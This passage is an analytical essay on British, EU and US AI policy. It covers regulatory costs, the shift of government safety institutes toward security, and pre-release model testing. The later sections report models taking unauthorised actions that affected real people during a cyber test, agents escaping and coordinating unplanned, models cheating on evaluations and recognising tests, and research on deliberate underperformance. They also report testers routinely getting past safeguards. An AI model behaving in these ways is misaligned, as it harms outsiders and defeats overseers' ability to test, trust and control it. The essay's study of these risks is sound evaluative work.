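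Some of the study's own researchers objected in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had apparently applied a compliance cost of 17% to all spending on AI. The 17% was meant only for high-risk systems, which they assumed were 10% of the total. On that assumption, the cost falls from 17% of all AI spending to 1.7%. It falls further because many companies already do some of what the law requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

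The researchers' arithmetic was right, but the 10% was a guess. The study acknowledged that nobody knew the real proportion, as the German MEP Axel Voss pointed out in a critique of the Commission's figures (Voss, 2022).

Small companies had a stronger complaint. A provider of high-risk AI needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking its work. CEPS estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. Commission staff had left this out of their estimate because they thought most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). A new company might well lack one. Voss quoted the study's warning that the upfront cost of one approval procedure could keep small firms out of the market.

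Companies that tried out the draft AI Act gave mixed evidence. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reported that many participants expected to need more than a year to comply after the technical standards were ready. They also complained that there were no standards yet, a complaint that proved justified when the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules. Some participants feared that the Act would put off foreign investors, but this was a forecast from companies with an interest in a lighter law.

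The 2021 estimates all came before the EU added its duties for general-purpose models. They cover the cost of regulating software that sorts CVs or scores credit, so they are almost no help in estimating the cost of regulating frontier developers.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

Economists have had longer to study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how companies in the EU use personal data since May 2018. British officials roughly estimated its effect on investment. They found that the law had raised an index of economic uncertainty by 0.19, and other research suggested that each one-point rise in the index lowered small firms' investment rates by 0.046. Multiplying the two gives a short-term fall of about 0.9%.

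Direct studies found much larger effects. In a 2018 paper, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. They estimated that the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%. Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They reported in 2022 that the GDPR had led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps had fallen by half.

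These are the best reasons to take the economic argument seriously, because they show that a broad technology law can quickly deter investors and small developers.

These results do not show that the GDPR did more harm than good, because neither accounts for the value of privacy, and some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. Jia and colleagues measured only the first months, when uncertainty was probably greatest. The GDPR also applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data, from multinationals to two-person start-ups, so it is a fair comparison for the EU's rules on high-risk AI but a poor one for a law that covers ten developers.

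Regulation does not always reduce innovation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted that product safety laws had encouraged companies to invent safer products, and concluded that neither theory nor evidence was "definitive" about the overall effect.

### Did companies keep products out of Europe?

Companies have delayed AI products in the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence features there, and they reached European iPhones only the following spring. In September 2025 it held back live translation on its AirPods. Both times it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Meta said in July 2024 that it would keep its next image-capable models out of the EU. It objected to how regulators applied data protection law to AI training.

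In each case, Europeans went without a product that people elsewhere could use. But the companies objected to competition and privacy laws rather than to a duty to test frontier models. The explanations also came from the companies themselves, and a company that dislikes a law has reason to blame it for a delay.

Britain had no AI statute, but it did not always get AI products sooner than the EU. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it excluded both Britain and the EU, and both got access the following February.

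Threats to leave are weaker evidence than actual delays, and ministers should give them less weight. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Jonathan Reynolds may still have been right to worry about losing frontier models in 2026, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and a company would lose less by leaving it.

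The evidence on investment is just as hard to interpret. In February 2025, six months after the AI Act entered into force, France announced €109 billion of private investment in AI, much of it for data centres. That September, Britain announced £31 billion from American technology companies. These were pledges, and governments have an incentive to announce large ones. Investors also had reasons unrelated to AI law, such as France's plentiful nuclear power.

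In 2023, British officials did not forecast that their preferred policy would have a large effect on foreign investment, because skills, research, trusted institutions and customers also mattered to investors.

### Did businesses want clearer rules?

Supporters of regulation argue that it can help companies by making the law clear and AI more trustworthy. The British government partly agreed. It warned against rigid legislation in its white paper, but it was also concerned that the lack of rules across sectors caused uncertainty and could "stifle innovation". In the impact assessment, officials cited interviews with AI companies which had found that uncertainty about regulation was a barrier to growth but regulation itself was not.

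Officials also made a rough estimate of what clearer regulation might be worth, but left it out of their totals. If better regulation closed 10% to 20% of the gap between their central and optimistic forecasts, British businesses would spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year on AI by 2025. Extra spending is not the same as extra profit, so this estimate cannot simply be set against the £834 million, but it shows how much the result depended on what officials counted.

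Businesses that wanted clarity did not necessarily want a new law, however. After Sunak's Royal Society speech, the CBI (2023), which represents British employers, welcomed his promise not to rush to regulate. It also called for "immediate effective governance" and asked the government to carry out the white paper with equal vigour. The CBI's *Next steps on AI regulation in the UK* asked for clear advisory bodies and resources. Ministers could have provided all of this without legislation.

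ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* makes a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The surveys it cites found that executives and IT professionals worried about the risks of AI, but didn't show what they wanted Parliament to do. The head of OpenUK, a group that promotes open technology, told ITPro that Sunak was right not to rush.

Voluntary principles may not provide much certainty, though. Legal scholar Karen Yeung and her colleague Emma Ahmed-Rengers doubted that the white paper could provide it without new legal rights or duties, according to the University of Birmingham's *The government’s preoccupation with innovation will cause the rule of law*. A company that follows guidance today cannot be sure that a regulator will enforce it or that the next government will keep it.

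Regulation could plausibly increase demand for AI by building trust, but the effect is hard to measure. When the government asked whether trust was an important driver of demand for AI, over half of those who answered agreed and about a quarter disagreed, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in 2024. Some who disagreed thought companies bought AI to save money or because they feared missing out. ChatGPT spread rapidly before any AI law existed, which suggests that people will use a product without waiting for a government to make it trustworthy, though a serious accident could change that.

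### A law for a handful of developers

The economic argument is much weaker against a targeted statute. In the British calculation for 2023, companies that only use AI bore 91% of the compliance costs of an EU-style law. Labour's proposed law would have put no duties on those companies, and it would not have required a start-up selling AI for accountants to set up a quality management system.

Officials never estimated the cost of such a law because all three of their policies covered AI in general. The government also gave no figures when it warned against even highly targeted measures in February 2024.

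Opponents of targeted laws reply that the burden also falls on businesses that use the regulated developers' models. A developer might raise its prices, forbid some uses of its model, or stop publishing the weights that start-ups build on. British officials cited a review that found businesses passed on between 20% and 100% of cost increases. A testing duty would probably add little per customer, since a frontier developer can divide the cost of one set of tests among millions of users. Losing open models would hurt start-ups more. But Zoe Lofgren's worry about this came largely from SB 1047's liability rules, and a duty to report or to share test results gives developers little reason to withhold their weights.

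When no law applies to the developer, responsibility can also fall on companies further down the supply chain. In the government's example of the biased recruitment tool, neither of the British firms facing possible claims had built the flawed model. If the developer had to test its model and disclose the results, both firms would know more about what they were buying. Smaller companies could benefit from that requirement even if they paid slightly more for the model.

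The other reply is that thresholds tend to cover more companies over time, so a law written for five eventually covers fifty. The EU's experience supports this, because its compute threshold came to cover many more models without anyone voting to extend it. But legislators have also loosened regulation, as when the EU postponed its high-risk rules and California followed SB 1047 with a law that required less of companies.

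That law's revenue test also protects start-ups, since a young company can train a very large model without taking on most of the duties. But a small company with a dangerous model avoids those duties too.

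## Why were security risks put first?

Governments that wanted to keep the cost of AI rules low had to decide which dangers to deal with first. Britain's Conservative government concentrated on the risks that AI might help people make weapons or launch cyberattacks, and that people might lose control of AI altogether. It set out its evidence in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper it released in October 2023 for the Bletchley summit.

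Officials admitted that the evidence of security risks was thin. Chatbots could already give tailored advice on laboratory work, but nobody knew whether this helped a weapon-maker more than a web search, because no study had properly compared the two. Models saved skilled hackers time but often gave invented or useless answers. AI agents failed at most tasks and tended to get stuck in loops.

Officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might gradually hand over decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better at making them, until taking those decisions back became too difficult. Or an AI system might act to reduce human control, which would require both a tendency to do so and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures. Experts disagreed about how likely this was, and officials called a catastrophe of this kind "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". The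 government therefore needed reasons for putting such dangers first that did not depend on proving them likely.

### The case for starting with security

Sunak's main argument was that the harm could be severe. He told the public not to lose sleep over losing control of AI, which some experts thought would never happen, but said the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it did. Some security harms might also be impossible to undo. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) quotes Google DeepMind's warning that once a model is openly available, the spread of its capabilities is irreversible. A released pathogen cannot be recalled either, whereas a regulator can make an employer stop using a biased recruitment tool, and a tribunal can compensate the applicants the tool rejected.

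Harm from bias can also be hard to reverse, as compensation could not fully undo what the Dutch benefits scandal did to thousands of families. Putting the most severe risks first can give priority to any catastrophe somebody can imagine, however unlikely. The argument works best for precautions such as testing a few models, which costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Even a small chance of catastrophe could justify that testing, but it is not a reason to do less about bias.

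Sunak also argued that only governments could properly assess national security risks. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) gave two reasons why: the tests need very sensitive knowledge, and private testers could get into legal trouble. She did not explain the legal risk, but in Britain it can be a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and people testing a model for weapons risks try to get such information from it.

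University researchers can test a chatbot for racial bias without a security clearance, so it made sense for the state to specialise in tests that nobody else could run. But UK AISI also had early access to models, which most of those researchers lacked, and it could have used that access to test for bias too.

Ministers expected existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, but no regulator clearly covered frontier models. Araujo and colleagues similarly defend the institutes' focus by arguing that the most advanced models change so quickly that governments benefit from a dedicated body to keep up with them. However, the Royal Academy of Engineering told the Lords committee that no regulator was directly responsible for bias and accuracy in language models either.

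Security was also easier to agree on. Labour kept the Conservatives' focus on frontier developers, and the American senators who proposed narrow licences in April 2024 came from both parties. Federal testing for weapons and cyberattacks continued after Trump returned to the White House, but Biden's order on discrimination did not. Political agreement is a practical advantage because a policy has to last to do much good, but it doesn't make security risks more important than other risks.

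### A wider mandate at first

UK AISI's original plans went well beyond security. The UK government expected it to test models for privacy harms, psychological effects, biased answers, discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions. It would do some of this testing after models were released, using incident reports and usage data. It might also build tools to find bias in training data.

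Meanwhile, ministers closed bodies that had advised them on these wider questions. In July 2023 they disbanded the AI Council, which had advised on the growth and use of AI since 2019, and in September the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Viscount Camrose told the Lords committee that the government needed more agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought the government had gone into "the tunnel of safety and security risks".

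The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, said the work was still balanced. The committee found some support for this, including funding for university research and a £400,000 competition for projects on fairness in AI. But UK AISI's budget to the end of the decade was about £400 million, a thousand times as much as the fairness competition.

### Two new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Three days earlier, Britain had declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, partly because ministers thought it did too little to address national security.

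In a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

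TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". On paper it had changed, because the founding plans included tests for bias and discrimination. Kyle may still have been right about the institute's daily work, if it was already doing little on those subjects. The new remit also covered present dangers as well as distant ones, since criminals were already using AI for scams.

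The American change was more openly political. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced plans to turn US AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

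CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It would also look for foreign influence exerted through rivals' AI and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments. The following month, Trump's AI Action Plan required officials to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework for managing AI risks.

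Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from public accountability and reducing long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness. Both were partly right. CAISI would still be the industry's main contact in government for testing (NIST, 2025), but it was now also supposed to help American companies innovate, which gave it a reason to play down bad results.

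### The critics

More than 100 organisations and experts objected to Sunak's priorities before UK AISI opened. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) describes the open letter they sent him on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The signatories included Britain's Trades Union Congress, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group.

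They called the summit a "closed door event" focused on speculation about remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling loan applicants by identity or postcode.

The signatories also argued that tackling such problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is partly right. Officials who have learned to get records from a company that sells recruitment software would be better prepared to get them from a frontier developer, but that experience would not teach them how to tell whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

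In October 2024 Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argued that the security agenda's focus on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons had drawn attention away from how armed forces already used AI for surveillance and targeting. Governments are well placed to test whether criminals can misuse a model, but they have less incentive to examine how they use models themselves.

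Three researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned the tests in May 2024. According to a summary by Araujo and colleagues, they argued that people can game benchmarks and red-teaming, that these methods cover bias and fairness poorly, and that testing a model in isolation does not show its effects in the different settings where people use it. The fairness of a recruitment tool, for example, depends partly on who applies and what managers do with its scores. The setting matters less for weapons tests, because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in any product.

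The Lords committee thought the government was shifting too far towards "a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", but it was at least as worried about losing AI's economic benefits as about present harms. It said wider concerns about global threats to human life were exaggerated. It also thought a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage, was unlikely within three years.

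The committee considered existing crimes a more immediate danger because AI made them easier and cheaper to commit. One witness, who ran a company that counters disinformation, estimated that Russia had spent at least $10 million on its campaign to influence the 2016 American election, and that a private individual could now produce comparable material for $1,000.

But the committee also wanted compulsory safety tests for the riskiest models, because it thought relying on a few companies' promises "would be naïve". It urged the government to appoint advisers to UK AISI from outside the security field, including ethicists and social scientists. It therefore accepted that the state should test for extreme risks, but did not want the state to neglect other work.

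### Did a focus on security favour secrecy and large companies?

The committee warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the officials who oversee them, and asked for stronger transparency rules at UK AISI. The concern had some basis, because when the government announced the institute's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow.

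That does not show that the institute treated Anthropic leniently. Officials who want to test unreleased models, whether for weapons risks or for bias, have to work closely with the few companies that make them. If a law guaranteed officials access, they would depend less on those companies' goodwill.

Testing for security risks involves more secrecy than testing for other risks. Researchers can publish a test for bias and let others repeat it, but publishing a detailed weapons test could teach somebody to make the weapon. When a test is secret, outsiders have to trust the result and may never hear about a mistake. Governments can also keep more secret than they need to, as Trump's officials did in 2026 when they withheld the procedure for reviewing models as well as the tests.

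### Could other regulators handle present harms?

Ministers answered the charge of neglect mainly by saying that existing regulators would deal with harms such as discrimination. The Lords committee asked ten regulators how many specialists they had and published the answers in February 2024. The table shows five of the answers, in full-time equivalents.

| Regulator | Field | Specialist staff |
|---|---|---|
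| Ofcom | Communications | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Finance | More than 75 data scientists and 3 staff in an AI lab |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | 9 on AI governance |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Medicines and medical devices | 1.5 on AI governance and 2 data scientists |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination | None |

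The Equality and Human Rights Commission had the most obvious responsibility for biased AI, but it had no AI specialists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. Several regulators lacked the expertise to audit an AI system, and there were gaps in their powers to demand information from developers and to examine AI in use. The penalties they could impose varied so much that companies might face different consequences for similar failures. The committee asked the government to give the main regulators standard powers and meaningful sanctions.

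The white paper promised a central team in government to support the regulators. Eight months later, in November 2023, officials from Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that they were still waiting to see what the team would look like. The department said it had 23 staff working on the team's functions.

Regulators were also short of money. If the government had divided the £10 million it set aside in February 2024 equally among Britain's 90 or so regulators, each would have received about £111,000. UK AISI's budget for 2023–24 alone was £35.5 million. The comparison is rough, since regulators had other income and some, such as Ofcom, already had plenty of experts. But ministers could not reasonably leave the problem of discrimination to a regulator that had nobody specialising in AI.

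Nine specialists, as many as the Information Commissioner's Office had, would have cost the equality regulator £900,000 a year at a generous £100,000 each, less than 3% of UK AISI's budget for the year. The critics were right about the neglect, but ministers could have remedied it by paying for these specialists without giving up the tests for weapons risks.

### Were the security risks speculative?

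In 2023 the charge was mostly fair, as the government's own discussion paper shows. By late 2026 it was no longer fair for cyberattacks, because models could break into UK AISI's best-defended simulated network, whereas the agents of 2023 had got stuck in loops.

Loss of control is harder to judge. Most people in 2023 would have considered the agents' 2026 escape and unplanned coordination to be science fiction. These incidents are good evidence of the abilities described in the 2023 paper, but weaker evidence of a lasting tendency to resist human control, because an agent can break a rule just to finish its task. Such an agent is still dangerous if its operator cannot stop it.

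Biological weapons remain the most uncertain case. By 2025 a model had answered questions better than most expert virologists in one study, but an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities, as the Lords committee pointed out.

The committee's three-year forecast runs until February 2027. None of the incidents that Kanishka Narayan described to Parliament came close to the committee's definition of a catastrophe, so the forecast may prove right about the harm, even though models improved enormously. But McLean had told the committee that, unlike pandemics, catastrophic risks from AI had no agreed warning signs, so early testing was a way to find some before anyone got hurt.

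The evidence also supports a broader idea of security than ministers' examples in 2025 suggested. Neither Kyle's list nor Lutnick's included loss of control, though the most worrying incidents a year later concerned it. UK AISI kept studying it, and in November 2026 its directors wrote to Andy Burnham, largely about whether people could still oversee AI.

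## Could testing work without legal powers, and what did it find?

To look for warning signs in unreleased models, UK AISI and US AISI relied on promises that companies made between November 2023 and August 2024. Some of these promises committed the companies to very little.

### What the companies promised

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met the main AI developers. According to *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement in which the UK government summarised the meeting, they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding. The chair's statement does not specify which models companies would share, how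 long before release, or what would happen if a company refused.

In the statement, governments accepted a growing role in the outside testing of models "developed within their countries" and agreed to work with other governments "as appropriate". The first phrase became important later. Most frontier developers were American, so, read literally, it gave Britain little claim to see their models early.

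British officials interpreted it more broadly. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that the companies had agreed governments should test their models before release, and that UK AISI had begun doing so. But in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers, with the exception of Google DeepMind, had not given the institute early access to their latest models. Outsiders could not check because nobody had published a list of what each company had shared.

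When MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, Rowe said such refusals contravened the Bletchley agreement. The agreement's wording hardly supports that, since a company could have withheld every unreleased model and still argued that it was working with governments on testing.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more detailed, but access was not their main focus. Sixteen companies promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, to publish a plan for staying below it, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company set its own limits and agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in assessing its models.

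Still, the commitments were specific enough for critics to accuse a company of breaking them. The companies that signed had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking that promise after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini*. They used an open letter because no law backed the promise.

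US AISI obtained the clearest promise of access. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive their major new models before and after release, and to work with them on research into risks and safeguards. It did not say in the announcement how early it would receive the models or which ones counted as major. Britain stood to benefit too, because the US and UK institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

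| Promise | What companies agreed to do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Work with governments on testing before and after release | Which models, how early, and for which governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Set and publish their own risk limits, and stop if they could not stay within them | Whether any government would test the models |
| US AISI agreements, August 2024 | Give US AISI major new models before and after release | How early, and which models counted as major |

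### Access in practice

Access improved after the spring of 2024. In June, Anthropic said that UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, argues that the testers probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. That is a guess, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because users have much more time than testers and may find dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

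By that November, AISI listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on testing their most advanced models. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026. So voluntary access worked fairly well for the leading developers, at least after the first few months. They had reasons to cooperate, since they got free testing from people with expertise they might lack, and cooperating helped their case that they could be trusted without a law.

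The most serious interruption came from the US government. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations without giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that an American official said the government wanted to secure its own country's systems first.

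The White House had been taking more control over advanced models for some months. In July it began deciding which organisations could use the newest ones, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was longer for Anthropic's models because the company had already left the institute out by 9 September.

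Reynolds feared in December that a testing law could make Britain lose access to frontier models. Three months earlier, Britain had temporarily lost some of that access without passing such a law. But a legal right to test might not have prevented this, because Anthropic would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and its own government had more power over it.

### The first published results

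UK AISI published its first results in May 2024. It tested five models that were already on the market, so it did not need early access, and it identified them only by colours. The models did well on the high-school-level hacking puzzles and poorly on the university-level ones. AISI also tested the models' scientific knowledge, ability to work independently, and safeguards.

For the science test, experts wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. The institute compared the models' answers with those of people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. Some of the comparisons relied on few people, with only two experts answering each basic biology question. Answering questions well also doesn't show that a model can do practical work, and when the testers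 asked for code to run laboratory robots, models sometimes invented functions that did not exist.

The models were much worse at working alone. Two of them completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a skilled software engineer less than an hour. Neither completed any of the longer tasks, which could take a person up to 20 hours. They made small errors, failed to check their work, and sometimes wrongly reported that they had finished a step.

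The most worrying result came from tests of the models' safeguards. When testers asked harmful questions directly, most models usually refused, although one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private set. When the testers used fairly basic attacks, with five tries at each question, every model they attacked answered almost every question at least once. The attacks also did little to reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, so a criminal might get accurate answers to harmful questions.

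AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. But the public could not tell which company had made which model, so customers could not use the results to choose a model, and no company had to defend a poor score.

### Two joint tests before release

The British and American institutes named the models in their next tests. They examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of early access, and both gave the developers their findings before release. They published the findings on Sonnet on 19 November and those on o1 on 18 December.

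The main scores are in two reports by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figures in brackets are for the best older model the institutes tested for comparison. The comparison models for o1 included the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
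| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving another AI model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was dramatically more capable than those already available. The clearest advance was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model had solved.

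The smaller differences in score don't mean much. The apprentice-level hacking test had only 13 tasks, according to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), so one extra solution raised a score by nearly eight percentage points. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% at this level in November's results and 46% in December's. The technical report also gives o1's own score as 36% in one place and 46% in another.

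The low scores for o1 need particular care because the version OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and the testers had to build workarounds. They warned that a better-adapted version might do better on many of the tests. A government that relied on the software engineering score could have concluded that o1 was less capable than its rival, even though the version tested was unfinished.

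Only US AISI published its biology results; UK AISI withheld its findings for both models. Sonnet did much worse than human experts on most of the multiple-choice questions, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when US AISI gave it specialist software.

Both institutes found that they could routinely get past the version of Sonnet's safeguards they tested. They did not report a similar test for o1, which they received without the full set of safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version. OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions the government tests but does not include the results.

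### From puzzles to company networks

These tests were snapshots, but UK AISI repeated its measurements for long enough to show a trend. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. By then, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and one had completed tasks that normally require a person with more than ten years' experience. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but this was getting harder for some models. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

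Progress in 2026 was faster still. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, the institute reported. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into its hardest simulated company network, which GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done. But the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show that a member of the public could use them to break into a bank.

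Governments do not need permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and found it behind the leading American models. But if testers find a danger in an open model after its release, the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

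Testing can also do harm. In one exercise that UK AISI disclosed in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests.

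### What a test cannot show

A model that fails to break into a network during a test may still be able to do so under other conditions. In December 2024 UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

Some simple arithmetic shows how easily testers can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, then

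chance of seeing nothing in *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, a test of ten runs will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 300 runs without the behaviour to say with 95% confidence that it occurs less than 1% of the time, and that conclusion would apply only to the situations they had tested. The unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 were common enough to appear in a fairly small test, but a much rarer problem might have been missed.

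Results also depend on how hard the testers try. On the American hacking challenges, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of individual attempts, but it solved 45% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. It was still solving new ones late in its allowance of 100 messages, after the other models had mostly stopped making progress. UK AISI later found that allowing models more computing power during a test changed their measured abilities and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. In the 2024 tests, the institutes spent much less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost. A patient attacker with a large budget may therefore get more out of a model than the published scores suggest.

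Tests can also overstate a model's abilities, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may get credit for a skill it does not have. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

A harder problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In one experiment, UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, testers learn little from a good result about how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

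A model could also deliberately underperform on a test. In December 2025 UK AISI published the results of a game in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify those models, but could not do so reliably. This makes a low score on a dangerous skill less reassuring, although it does not show that commercial models deliberately underperform.

In a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that whether a model's output is dangerous usually depends on who uses it and for what. Better tests would not remove this objection. A fraudulent email can read just like an honest one, so a model asked to write it may have no information showing that the sender is a criminal. An email filter is better placed to stop the fraud because it can check the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought testing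 models was useful as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

Their argument fits cyber capabilities well. The same skill that lets a model break into a network also lets a company find its own weaknesses before attackers do, as British officials did in their pilots. A test can measure that skill, but whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who gets the model and how quickly defenders fix the weaknesses it finds.

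The argument is less persuasive when an agent causes harm without anyone asking it to. Nobody at UK AISI wanted Mythos 5 to act against outsiders, so part of the problem was the model's own behaviour. The setting also mattered, because the model could not have reached those people without an internet connection.

### What did the tests change?

The best-documented results of testing are flaws that companies then fixed. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances an attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also received more than a dozen reports from UK AISI about weaknesses in its safeguards, and some of the reports led to fixes. The same month, Anthropic wrote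 that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, and that it had redesigned them as a result.

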